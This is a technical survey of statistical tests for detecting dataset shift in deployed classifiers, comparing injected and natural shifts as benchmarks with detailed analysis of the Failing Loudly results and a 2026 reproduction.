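# Injected and Natural Shifts as Benchmarks for Dataset-Shift Detectors

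## How shift detectors work and how a benchmark tests them

A dataset-shift detector is a statistical procedure that compares the inputs a deployed machine-learning model receives with the inputs its developers validated it on, and raises an alarm when the two differ. Accuracy measured before deployment holds only for data like the validation data, and the outcome labels (the correct answers for new inputs) that would reveal a drop in accuracy often arrive late or never, so the detector works without them. Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are collections of cases where they know whether a shift is present. Most benchmarks contain injected shifts, which researchers create by altering held-out data, for instance by adding noise to images or deleting a class. Others use natural shifts, which arose from differences in how people collected the data, such as a different hospital,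 camera or year. Injected shifts take little effort to create and can be controlled exactly, but only experiments can show whether they are also easier to detect and whether the detector that performs best on them also performs best on natural shifts.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) illustrates the problem with an example. In August, a team trains a classifier to predict pneumonia from chest X-rays, using data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. The classifier marks about 0.1% of new patients positive for several months, then 5% in January. Since the classifier is the same, the X-rays must have changed. The clinic doesn't yet have confirmed diagnoses for the January patients, so it cannot tell whether the classifier is still accurate or what the true rate of pneumonia is.

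Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* that the European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor a system after it reaches the market, when they can expect new images but no labels.

### Kinds of shift

The source, P, is the distribution on which the developers validated the model, and the target, Q, is the distribution of the data it now receives. An input (an X-ray) is written x, an outcome (pneumonia or not) is y, and p and q are probabilities under the source and target. The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes can be factored in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y), and the standard types of shift differ in which factor changes between source and target.

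Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation of outcome to input stays the same, so q(x, y) = q(x) p(y|x). For example, the clinic begins to treat older patients, whose X-rays show different findings, but the probability of pneumonia given any particular X-ray is unchanged. Under label shift, the class proportions change but the inputs within each class stay the same, so q(x, y) = q(y) p(x|y). For example, a winter outbreak makes pneumonia more common, but infected lungs look the same on X-rays as they did in August. Under concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. If physicians adopt a stricter definition of pneumonia, an X-ray that counted as positive in August may count as negative in January.

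These types of shift overlap. Lipton and colleagues consider predicting pneumonia when the only input is whether the patient coughs. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of everyone else does. A coughing patient then has about a 0.9% chance of having pneumonia if its prevalence is 0.1%, and about a 32% chance if its prevalence is 5%. The coughing rates in both groups stay the same, so this is label shift, but P(Y|X) also changes substantially. The difficult case for detection is therefore only pure concept shift, where P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not.

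Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of groups that were all present in the source. Koch and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that developers validate on images from many sites and that then runs mostly in hospitals with poorer equipment. The source included every kind of image found in the target, but in different proportions.

A detector that receives only inputs cannot detect a pure concept shift. Because p(x) = q(x), anything computed from the inputs, whether a pixel average, a compressed representation or the deployed classifier's own prediction, has the same distribution in source and target. The detector's alarm rate on the shifted data therefore equals its false-alarm rate, however much data it collects. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the e-commerce company Trendyol, uses data streams that keep P(X) fixed by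 construction while P(Y|X) changes, and gives its tests the pair (X, Y). Including Y helps when it is a real outcome, but not when it is a fixed model's prediction, which is a function of X and so adds no information about the shift.

### Two-sample tests

Most detectors rest on a two-sample test, a procedure for deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. The test starts from the null hypothesis that they do, P = Q. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the routine. The analyst first fixes a significance level α, usually 0.05. She then computes a statistic, one number that tends to be small when the samples agree and large when they differ. From it she obtains the p-value,

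$$\hat p = \Pr(T \ge \hat t \mid P = Q),$$

the probability that two samples from one and the same distribution would give a statistic T at least as large as the observed value t̂. If the p-value falls below α, she rejects the null hypothesis, which for a shift detector means raising an alarm.

A shift detector makes each decision on a batch of target samples called a window. A p-value of 0.01 means that, if there were no shift, a discrepancy at least this large would appear in about one in a hundred windows. It is not the probability that no shift occurred. If the detector raises no alarm, there may still be a shift, because the window may be too small to reveal it.

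The false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when no shift is present, and a valid test keeps it at or below α. A clinic that runs a test at α = 0.05 on a fresh window every week should still expect up to two or three false alarms a year. Power is the probability of an alarm when a shift is present. It depends on the size of the shift, the window, and how well the statistic suits the type of change, which the analyst usually does not know in advance.

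Theory alone cannot determine a detector's power. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, observe that even a test whose errors vanish with unlimited data has no guarantee at a fixed sample size without assumptions about the two distributions. Benchmark designers therefore have to choose shifts and measure power on them. The resulting ranking of detectors depends partly on the shifts they chose, so it matters whether those shifts resemble the ones that occur in deployment.

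### From images to an alarm

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) detect shift by reducing each input to a few numbers, running a two-sample test on those numbers, and deciding from the result whether the data have shifted. They reduce the inputs first because tests on raw images work badly, and kernel tests in particular lose power as the dimension grows. An image has 784 pixel values in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 3,072 in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. In their experiments, principal components analysis (which keeps the directions of greatest variance), random projections and autoencoders (networks that compress an image and reconstruct it) each reduce an image to 32 numbers.

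Dimensionality reduction maps many different images to the same few numbers, so a detector that relies on it can't detect a shift that affects only the discarded information. Rabanser and colleagues concede that such shifts are trivial to construct, but speculate that they are very unlikely when no adversary is at work. This is an empirical claim, and a benchmark tests it only for the shifts it includes.

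*Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests per dimension.* After reduction to K numbers per image, the simplest method tests each number separately. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic for one dimension is the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distribution curves,

$$Z = \sup_z |F_p(z) - F_q(z)|,$$

where F_p(z) is the share of source values at or below z and F_q(z) the same share for the target. With 32 tests at 5% each, at least one would give a false alarm about 81% of the time if the tests were independent. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by raising an alarm only when the smallest of the K p-values is below α/K, here about 0.0016. The method is sensitive to a change in the distribution of any single dimension, and cannot register a change in how dimensions vary together when each one taken alone looks the same. The correction is also conservative: Koch and colleagues measured a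 false-alarm rate notably below the nominal 5% for a test of this kind.

*Black-box shift detection.* BBSD uses the deployed classifier f as the reduction step, and tests whether its outputs have changed. Its justification comes from label shift. Let ŷ = f(x) be the predicted class. If the inputs within each class stay the same, then so does the classifier's pattern of hits and errors within each class, and therefore

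$$q(\hat y) = \sum_y p(\hat y \mid y)\, q(y).$$

The table of values p(ŷ, y) is the confusion matrix. Lipton and colleagues prove that when this matrix is invertible and every class in the target also occurs in the source, the distribution of predictions stays the same if and only if the distribution of true classes does. In the cough example, a classifier that predicts pneumonia for every coughing patient marks 10.08% of patients positive at a prevalence of 0.1%, and 14% at a prevalence of 5%. Most of its positive predictions are wrong, but the share of patients it marks positive still rises with prevalence. The method fails with a coin flip, whose confusion matrix is not invertible, because it would mark half the patients positive at any prevalence.

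The soft version, BBSDs, takes the classifier's full vector of C class probabilities and applies a KS test to each, with the Bonferroni threshold α/C. It is sensitive to changes in the classifier's confidence as well as in its choices. The hard version, BBSDh, keeps only the predicted class and compares class counts with Pearson's chi-squared statistic,

$$X^2 = \sum_{c=1}^{C}\left[\frac{(a_c-A_c)^2}{A_c} + \frac{(b_c-B_c)^2}{B_c}\right],$$

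where a_c and b_c are the numbers of source and target samples that the classifier assigns to class c, and A_c and B_c are the numbers to expect if source and target had the same class proportions. Without a shift, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom. BBSDh is sensitive only to changes in how often the classifier predicts each class. For covariate shift neither version has the theorem behind it, since new inputs can leave the outputs as they were, though Rabanser and colleagues report that BBSD worked well on many such shifts anyway.

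*Maximum mean discrepancy.* MMD compares whole distributions at once by means of a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Rabanser and colleagues use k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart; they set σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample. For n source samples x and m target samples x′, the estimate that Gretton and colleagues derive for the squared MMD is

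$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\ne j} k(x'_i,x'_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x'_j).$$

The statistic is the average similarity within the source sample plus the average similarity within the target sample, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If both samples come from the same distribution, these terms cancel on average.

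The p-value comes from a permutation test. The analyst pools both samples, then repeatedly shuffles the pool, splits it into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes the statistic. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a statistic at least as large as the original. Without a shift, the labels "source" and "target" are interchangeable, so the original split is statistically no different from a shuffled one. This is why, as *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains, the permutation procedure controls the false-alarm rate at any sample size.

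With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so with unlimited data the test can detect any difference. With a window of realistic size, it mainly detects differences at the distance scale set by σ. The computation required grows with the square of the sample size, so Rabanser and colleagues ran their MMD tests on no more than 1,000 target samples.

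*Deep-kernel MMD.* A Gaussian kernel applies the same notion of similarity everywhere. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, illustrate what this misses with two mixtures of nine clusters. The clusters sit in the same places in both, but in one mixture they are all round and in the other each stretches in its own way. A single fixed kernel needs many samples to tell the two apart. Their remedy is to learn the kernel:

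$$k_\omega(x,x') = \big[(1-\epsilon)\,\kappa(\phi_\omega(x),\phi_\omega(x')) + \epsilon\big]\, g(x,x').$$

Here φ_ω is a neural network with parameters ω that extracts features, κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features, g is a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs, and ε is a number between 0 and 1 that keeps the kernel valid even if training goes wrong. Liu and colleagues train ω to maximise the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation, a ratio that governs the test's power in large samples. They train on one part of the source and target data and run the permutation test on the rest, because otherwise they would have to retrain the kernel for every shuffle. The test is sensitive to differences whose shape varies across the input space, if the training part is large enough for the network to learn them.

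*The domain-classifier test.* Here the analyst labels source samples 0 and target samples 1, in equal numbers, and trains a new classifier on part of the data to tell them apart. The statistic is its accuracy on the n remaining samples. If P = Q the task is impossible, and the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability ½. If the classifier's expected accuracy is ½ + γ, Lopez-Paz and Oquab give the approximate power as

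$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{n} - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)/2}{\sqrt{1/4-\gamma^2}}\right),$$

with Φ the cumulative normal distribution. A classifier that is right 60% of the time gives a power of about 64% with 100 held-out samples, and more than 99% with 500. The formula also exposes a trade-off, because samples that go into training raise γ and samples held back for testing raise n.

The test is sensitive to any difference the classifier can learn from the available data, including differences irrelevant to the deployed model's task. Koch and colleagues use a variant that compares the classifier's average raw score on the two samples instead of measuring its accuracy. Liu and colleagues explain that this variant uses information that accuracy discards, because accuracy counts confident and borderline answers the same. They also show that both variants are MMD tests with particular kernels,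 so the two families of tests are less distinct than they appear.

The domain classifier and the deep kernel must be trained on target data before they can test for shift, while BBSD needs only the classifier that is already running.

### Windows and single samples

All these methods test a window as a whole. A separate field, out-of-distribution or outlier detection, tests whether each individual input is unlike anything in the source. Each kind of method can miss what the other catches. Every January X-ray with pneumonia resembles X-rays from the training data, so an outlier detector should not flag any of them. The evidence of a shift is that their rate has risen from one per thousand to fifty. Koch and colleagues make the same argument about subpopulation shift in general, where by definition no single image is an outlier. Conversely, an outlier detector easily catches one badly corrupted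 image in a window of a thousand, but that image hardly changes a two-sample statistic.

An alarm on a window does not identify the inputs responsible. The domain classifier partly helps with this because it scores every sample, and Rabanser and colleagues use those scores to select the samples most typical of the target. An alarm also does not establish that the deployed model is doing worse. A shift is harmful if it lowers the model's accuracy, and many shifts do not. This distinction matters more as windows grow, because a consistent test will detect any difference in the inputs, however trivial, given enough data.

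### What a benchmark supplies, and how it keeps score

A benchmark for shift detectors needs a reference sample from the source, a shifted sample to represent the target, an unshifted control and a window size. Rabanser and colleagues randomly split each dataset into training, validation and test parts, shift only the test part, and have the detector compare it with the validation part. The control is an unshifted test part. They vary the strength of the shift, the window size (10 to 10,000 samples) and the affected fraction δ, which is the share of target samples that the injection changes (10%, 50% or 100%).

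The unshifted control matters as much as the shifted data, because a detector that always raises an alarm catches every shift. In Pullu and colleagues' test on Trendyol's data, the per-dimension KS method raised an alarm on 100% of both shifted and unshifted stretches, because columns resembling identification numbers differed between the samples whether or not there was a shift. The control must also be free of shift, which can be hard to ensure. Rabanser and colleagues found a detectable difference even between the official training and test images of MNIST. For natural shifts, a careful benchmark splits the source data at random and compares the two halves.

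The simplest score is the detection rate, the share of repetitions in which the p-value falls below α. It estimates power, and its precision depends on the number of repetitions. Rabanser and colleagues average over five random splits, so the rate for any single setting can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. With so few splits, a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would show no false alarms about three times out of four. Their averages over many settings are steadier. Koch and colleagues draw 100 windows per setting and estimate the false-alarm rate in the same way from pairs of source samples. On real datasets, Liu and colleagues also train the detector ten times, with 100 test subsets each time, so their results reflect variation between training runs as well as between test subsets.

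Comparing detection rates at a nominal α of 5% penalizes conservative tests, whose actual false-alarm rate is below 5%, and favors tests whose actual rate is above it. The true-positive rate at a 5% false-alarm rate corrects for this. The benchmark runs the detector on many unshifted windows, sets the threshold at the score that only 5% of them exceed, and reports the share of shifted windows that score above it. Every detector then has the same false-alarm rate, up to the error in estimating the threshold.

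AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted window scores higher than a randomly chosen unshifted one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones no clinic would tolerate, it can hide large differences between detectors at the thresholds a clinic would accept. For example, a detector might score half of all shifted windows above every unshifted window and be unable to tell the other half from unshifted ones. Its AUROC would be 0.75, and at a 5% false-alarm rate it would catch about 52% of shifts. A second detector, whose scores for shifted and unshifted windows follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, can have the same AUROC but catch only about 24% of shifts at that false-alarm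 rate.

All three scores depend on how many inputs the detector judges at once. Studies of outlier detection often report AUROC for single images, while studies of shift detection may report it for windows of several hundred, so an AUROC of 0.9 represents very different performance in each. Even among window-based detectors, comparing results on an injected shift and a natural shift is informative only if the window size is the same for both.

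## Noise, image changes and class removal in the Failing Loudly benchmark

Several later benchmarks copy their injected shifts from *Failing Loudly*, which Rabanser and colleagues posted in 2018 and published at NeurIPS in 2019. The study tests every combination of ten injected shifts, three fractions of affected images and eight window sizes on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets. One detector can find a shift in 50 images that another misses in 1,000, and much of the difference comes from settings the experimenters chose.

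### The ten injected shifts

Each dataset supplies 10,000 validation images as the source sample and 10,000 test images to alter. A window contains 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or all 10,000 of the test images. Rabanser and colleagues reshuffle the validation and test images five times but keep the training images fixed. The repetitions therefore show how results vary with the validation and test samples, but not with the images used to train the classifier.

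Three of the ten shifts add Gaussian noise. They add an independent random number to every pixel of an affected image, with mean 0 and a standard deviation σ of 1 (small), 10 (medium) or 100 (large). Failing Loudly gives no unit for σ, but the three settings only make sense if brightness runs from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, even σ = 1 would obscure the image, and every detector should detect the shift.

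Failing Loudly also doesn't specify whether it clips pixel values outside the valid range, which matters at σ = 100. Half of the noise values added to a black MNIST background pixel are negative. Clipping at 0 leaves the pixel black in those cases and raises its average brightness by about 40, whereas without clipping the average doesn't change. A benchmark that copies "σ = 100" without these details may therefore contain a different shift.

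Three more shifts are geometric, combining random rotation, translation and zoom. The respective settings are 10°, 5% and 10% for the small shift; 40°, 20% and 20% for the medium one; and 90°, 40% and 40% for the large one. Rabanser and colleagues call these changes more natural than the others, though they are also injected.

The adversarial shift uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes an image so as to mislead a particular classifier f:

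$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

L is the classifier's loss, which grows as its answer gets worse. Each pixel's value goes up or down by the same small amount ε, whichever increases the loss. The paper gives no value for ε.

The knock-out removes a fraction δ of the images in class 0 (zeros in MNIST, aeroplanes in CIFAR-10), whereas for noise δ is a fraction of all images. Class 0 is only about a tenth of the data, so a knock-out with δ = 10% removes about 1% of all images.

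The last two shifts combine the medium image change with class removal. One changes half of the images and removes a fraction δ of class 0. The other keeps only images of class 0 and changes a fraction δ of them.

Later studies borrowed these settings but changed them. *Failing Conceptually* (2021) keeps the windows, the fractions and the three noise levels, but by default removes images from the largest class, and adds imbalances in visual attributes such as colour. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) applies the same ideas to tables of numbers, so noise can affect half of the columns as well as half of the rows. On ImageNet, *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses noise with σ between 0.1 and 1, rotations of 5° to 25°, and FGSM with ε between 0.00007 and 0.0005. Detection rates for "Gaussian noise" or "adversarial shift" are therefore not comparable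 between papers unless the settings match.

### What the detectors found

The table gives detection rates at α = 0.05 for the two combinations that Rabanser and colleagues single out as best: BBSD with soft outputs and per-output KS tests, and MMD on an untrained autoencoder with random weights. Each rate pools 30 trials (two datasets, three fractions of affected data and five splits).

| Injected shift | BBSD, 100 samples | BBSD, 1,000 | BBSD, 10,000 | MMD, 1,000 |
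|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | 3% | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Medium noise | 13% | 23% | 37% | 30% |
| Large noise | 63% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Small image change | 30% | 70% | 93% | 63% |
| Medium image change | 67% | 90% | 100% | 70% |
| Large image change | 70% | 97% | 100% | 87% |
| Adversarial (FGSM) | 43% | 83% | 90% | 40% |
| Knock-out of class 0 | 7% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Medium image change and knock-out | 93% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
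| Class 0 only, with medium image change | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Not all injected shifts are easy to detect. BBSD detects small noise in 3 of 30 trials even with 10,000 images. This is weak evidence that it detects the shift at all, because a test that could not detect the shift and had a 5% false-alarm rate would produce three or more alarms in 30 independent trials about one time in five. Rabanser and colleagues list medium noise among both the easy and the hard shifts in their discussion, but it belongs with the hard ones, since its detection rate is 37% at the largest window.

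Failing Loudly also describes detection rates above 50% as better than chance. The chance level for a test at α = 0.05 is 5%, so this description understates what the detectors achieve with small windows. It also makes 50% look like a meaningful boundary when it is only a convenient mark.

Failing Loudly also concludes that small shifts are harder to detect than medium ones, and medium ones harder than large ones. This holds within the noise settings and within the image changes. However, the paper's averages also count the knock-out as small, the adversarial shift as medium and both combinations as large, and no common measure of size supports this grouping. The medium image change on its own is tested with 10%, 50% and 100% of the images affected, but in combination with the knock-out it always affects 50%, which leaves out the hardest case, 10%. The rise in the detection rate at 100 samples,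 from 67% for the image change alone to 93% for the combination, may be due more to this than to the missing zeros.

Failing Loudly is best known for its ranking of detectors, which is based on averages over all ten shifts. The next table gives these averages by window size, with MMD included only up to 1,000 samples.

| Representation and test | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBSD, soft outputs, KS | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
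| Untrained autoencoder, KS | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Raw pixels, KS | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Trained autoencoder, KS | 18% | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| Random projection, KS | 15% | 27% | 55% | 68% |
| Principal components, KS | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Domain classifier, binomial | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| BBSD, hard predictions, chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
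| Raw pixels, MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |
| BBSD, soft outputs, MMD | 16% | 35% | 50% | – |

BBSD with soft outputs has the highest average from 20 samples up, but its lead over the untrained autoencoder shrinks to two points with 10,000 samples. Seldon, which makes software for monitoring deployed models, cites the paper in its documentation as the reason for offering untrained autoencoders and BBSD as reduction steps.

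The domain classifier does badly with 100 samples or fewer because it must use half of the window for training. With a window of 10 and an equal number of source images, a deep network is trained on ten images and tested on the other ten, and the binomial test raises an alarm only if the network classifies at least nine of those ten correctly. With larger windows, the domain classifier performs about as well as several of the other methods.

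The choice of test also matters. With the same classifier outputs and 1,000 samples, KS tests give 70% and MMD gives 50%. This is probably because a confident classifier puts nearly all its probability on one class. The typical distance between two output vectors is then the distance between two different classes, which sets the width of the MMD kernel. If noise lowers an image's top probability from 0.999 to 0.98, the kernel value hardly changes. The KS test depends only on how values rank, so it can detect a large change if most images shift this way.

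On average, BBSD beats MMD on the untrained autoencoder by 70% to 61% at 1,000 samples, but this average includes five shifts with a geometric change and only three with noise alone. On the three noise shifts the order reverses, with 40% for BBSD and 46% for MMD. That difference is only five trials out of 90, so it doesn't establish that MMD is better at detecting noise, but a benchmark that injected only noise would have given no reason to prefer BBSD. Rankings can also change with the images. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) reports that MMD was less accurate than both BBSD and domain classifiers on retinal images, whereas here MMD on an autoencoder beats the domain classifier at every window up to 1,000.

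### How the affected fraction dilutes a shift

The affected fraction has a large and predictable effect. Let R be the distribution the target would have if the injection changed every image. If it changes only a fraction δ, the target is a mixture of unchanged and changed images:

$$Q = (1-\delta)P + \delta R.$$

MMD measures the distance between the average kernel features of two distributions, written μ. Averages of a mixture are mixtures of averages, so

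$$\mu_Q - \mu_P = \delta(\mu_R - \mu_P), \qquad \mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \delta^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,R).$$

Changing a tenth of the images thus gives a hundredth of the squared MMD that changing all of them would. Without a shift, the estimate of the squared MMD from n samples on each side fluctuates around zero by an amount proportional to 1/n. The shift can be detected once δ² MMD²(P,R) is several times larger than this fluctuation, so the number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/δ². Detecting a shift in half of the images takes about 4 times as many samples as detecting one in all of them, and a shift in 10% takes about 100 times as many.

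The same rule holds for the other tests. The KS test measures the gap between cumulative curves, which shrinks to δ times its full size. The test's p-value depends on the sample size times the square of that gap. Even if a domain classifier recognised every changed image, its accuracy could be at most ½ + δ/2, because the unchanged target images look exactly like source images. At δ = 10% this limit is 55%. By the power formula of Lopez-Paz and Oquab, the classifier would then need about 270 held-out samples for an even chance of detecting the shift.

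An outlier detector avoids this penalty if changed images are unmistakable, because it needs only one in the window. When δ = 10%, a window of 30 images has a 96% probability of containing at least one. Rabanser and colleagues similarly suggest, based on their results, that outlier detection may suit the 10% case better.

In Failing Loudly's averages for each fraction δ, detection improves as δ rises, but less steeply than the formula predicts. At 1,000 samples, BBSD's detection rate is 54% when δ = 10%, 72% when δ = 50% and 84% when δ = 100%. To reach a rate of 50%, it needs between 20 and 50 samples at δ = 100%, about 50 at δ = 50%, and between 500 and 1,000 at δ = 10%. Reducing δ from 100% to 10% therefore multiplies the number of samples needed by between 10 and 50, while the formula predicts a factor of 100.

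Part of the discrepancy comes from the two combined shifts, which stay large however small δ is, because one always changes half of the images and the other always removes nine of the ten classes. BBSD detects both in every trial at 1,000 samples. Without them, its detection rates would be about 43%, 65% and 80%. It would then need between 1,000 and 10,000 samples to reach 50% at δ = 10%, compared with 20 to 50 for fully applied shifts. That is a factor of 20 to 500, which is consistent with 100 but too wide a range to confirm it. Averaging over shifts of different sizes also obscures the effect, because BBSD detects some of them at every fraction and misses small noise at every fraction.

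### The 2026 reproduction

Pullu and colleagues repeated part of the benchmark to check their software before testing it on Trendyol's production data. They reproduced three baselines: KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on 32 random projections, and MMD with a Gaussian kernel. Averaged over window sizes, the absolute difference between their detection rates and the published ones was 3.0 to 5.3 percentage points, depending on the method. Each published average rests on 300 trials, so chance alone can shift it by about three percentage points, and the new rates have sampling error too. Sampling error can therefore explain most of the disagreement.

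The exception is random projections, for which Pullu and colleagues' rate was 14 points lower than the published one at both 10 and 1,000 samples. At 10 samples the KS statistic can take only a few values, which can make a test with a strict threshold erratic, but they found no full explanation for the gap at 1,000. They did not rerun BBSD, the autoencoders or the domain classifier. The reproduction therefore supports the design and the baseline numbers, but the finding that BBSD ranks first still depends on the original experiments.

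Failing Loudly also reports results for each type of shift, which show differences that the published averages hide. It gives the window size at which the median p-value falls below 0.05. For KS tests on raw pixels, this is 50 samples when Gaussian noise affects every image (δ = 100%), 200 when it affects half of them, and 10,000 when it affects a tenth. Image changes require 200 samples at δ = 100% and 500 at δ = 50%, and even 10,000 are not enough at δ = 10%. Both sequences fit the 1/δ² rule about as well as the coarse grid of window sizes allows. If image changes need between 100 and 200 samples at δ = 100%, the rule predicts 400 to 800 at δ = 50% and more than 10,000 at δ = 10%.

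MMD on raw pixels is much less sensitive to noise. Its median p-value falls below 0.05 only when the noise affects every image and the window contains 1,000 samples. Both tests use the same pixels, so the difference must come from how the tests compare them.

MNIST probably explains much of it. Pixels near the edge are black in almost every image. Noise moves about half of these values above zero, so the cumulative distributions of source and target differ by about 0.5 at zero whether σ is 1 or 100. With a Bonferroni correction for 784 pixels, the KS test then needs roughly 20 to 40 samples at δ = 100%, 80 to 170 at δ = 50% and 2,600 to 4,100 at δ = 10%, depending on the size of the source sample. These sample sizes agree well with the window sizes at which Pullu and colleagues detected the noise. The agreement can only be approximate because their medians also include CIFAR-10, where few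 pixels have the same value in every image.

MMD compares whole images by their distance. Noise with standard deviation σ adds about σ² per pixel to the squared distance between a clean image and a noisy one. Over 784 pixels, this adds about 784 for small noise, 78,400 for medium noise and 7.84 million for large noise. The squared distance between two different MNIST digits is typically several million, so only large noise is comparable to the ordinary variation between digits. Small and medium noise barely change the value of a kernel whose width matches that variation.

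The order of the two tests reverses for the knock-out. At 1,000 samples, MMD detects it in 60% of trials on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10, while neither KS method exceeds 27% on MNIST or 13% on CIFAR-10. Removing a tenth of the images can't move any pixel's cumulative curve by more than about 0.10, and with 1,000 samples and 784 corrected tests, an alarm requires a gap of roughly 0.08 to 0.10. Few pixels, if any, differ enough between zeros and other digits to produce that gap, but MMD adds up the small differences over the whole image. The knock-out changes P(X) because the images of the missing class disappear, although Pullu and colleagues describe it as a change in P(Y) that does not directly modify P(X).

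Pooled over both datasets, MMD on raw pixels detects the knock-out in about 43% of these trials. BBSD detected it in 40% in the original study at the same window size, even though the knock-out is a label shift, which BBSD's theorem covers. The theorem guarantees that the predictions change, but the change may be too small to detect in 1,000 images.

Pullu and colleagues also ran two methods that were not in the original study, and checked both on 60 comparisons without a shift. A faster approximation of MMD had a false-alarm rate consistent with 5%, though with so few comparisons an observed rate of 10% would also have been consistent with 5%. The other method averages the distance between the two samples along random directions and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a fixed threshold. Its false-alarm rate was between 50% and 100%, so an alarm on a shifted window is very weak evidence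 that it detected the shift.

### Why the representation matters so much

The adversarial shift shows most clearly how the choice of representation determines whether a detector finds a shift. In Pullu and colleagues' reproduction, on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 samples, neither KS method detected the shift in any of its 15 trials, and MMD detected it in one. In the original study, BBSD detected it in 25 of 30 trials (83%) at the same window size. Only 15 of those trials used MNIST, so BBSD must have detected the shift in at least 10 of the 15 CIFAR-10 trials. A difference in ε between the two studies could explain some of the gap, but is unlikely to explain all of it unless the attacks differed greatly in strength.

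FGSM is hard to detect with pixel tests because it raises a given pixel slightly in some images and lowers it slightly in others, so the distribution of that pixel's brightness across the window stays almost the same. But the small changes add up in the classifier's outputs. Suppose an output responds roughly linearly to each of D pixels, with similar sensitivity w. Random noise of size σ raises the output through some pixels and lowers it through others, so most of the effect cancels and the output changes by about wσ√D. FGSM changes each pixel by ε in whichever direction moves the output the same way, so the total change is wεD. For the same change per pixel, FGSM therefore moves the output about √D times as far, which is 28 times on MNIST and 55 times on CIFAR-10.

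The same reasoning explains BBSD's weakness on small and medium noise. A classifier trained to recognise digits or animals largely ignores random changes in brightness of 1 or 10 units out of 255, so its outputs, which are all that BBSD tests, stay nearly the same. An untrained autoencoder has not learned to ignore noise, which may be why MMD on its output detected large noise in 50% of trials with 10 samples, compared with 17% for BBSD.

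BBSD, the classifier-based method, again detects geometric changes better than pixel-based methods do. Pullu and colleagues tested two combinations of image changes and missing classes. With 1,000 samples, all three pixel-based methods detected the shift in 100% of trials on MNIST but only about 60% on CIFAR-10. BBSD had detected the same combinations in every trial on both datasets. Photographs vary so much in position, colour and background that shifting or rotating one does not make its individual pixels unusual, but it often makes the classifier less certain of what the photograph shows.

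BBSD's insensitivity to faint noise is only a defect for some uses. If the noise changes neither the predictions nor the correct answers, accuracy stays the same, so an operator who only wants to detect harmful shifts does not need an alarm. A test on the pixels would be better for detecting that a camera sensor has begun to fail. The benchmark's detection rate counts the lack of an alarm as a miss for either use.

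After detecting a shift, Rabanser and colleagues try to determine whether it is harmful. They take the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target, obtain true labels for only those images, and measure the deployed classifier's accuracy on them. For the medium image change on MNIST, this accuracy was well below the accuracy on source data, so they classed the shift as harmful. They report that approximating the target accuracy well requires only a hundredth to a thousandth as many labels as there are samples. However, the selection can exaggerate the damage. If a tenth of a window has changed and the domain classifier picks out mainly those images, the measured accuracy mainly reflects the changed tenth, while accuracy over the whole window may have fallen only slightly.

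## Graded image corruptions as detector tests

*Failing Loudly* leaves out details such as the unit of its noise, so other researchers cannot rebuild its shifts exactly. Two public collections of corrupted images, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, avoid this problem because everyone can test on the same files. Hendrycks and Dietterich first described ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), which they replaced with *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They wanted to measure how well image classifiers cope with everyday corruptions rather than worst-case adversarial changes. According to *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they also hoped that a standard dataset would prevent researchers from cherry-picking results. Studies of shift detection later used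 the collections, with the clean images as the source and the corrupted ones as the target.

### How the suites are made

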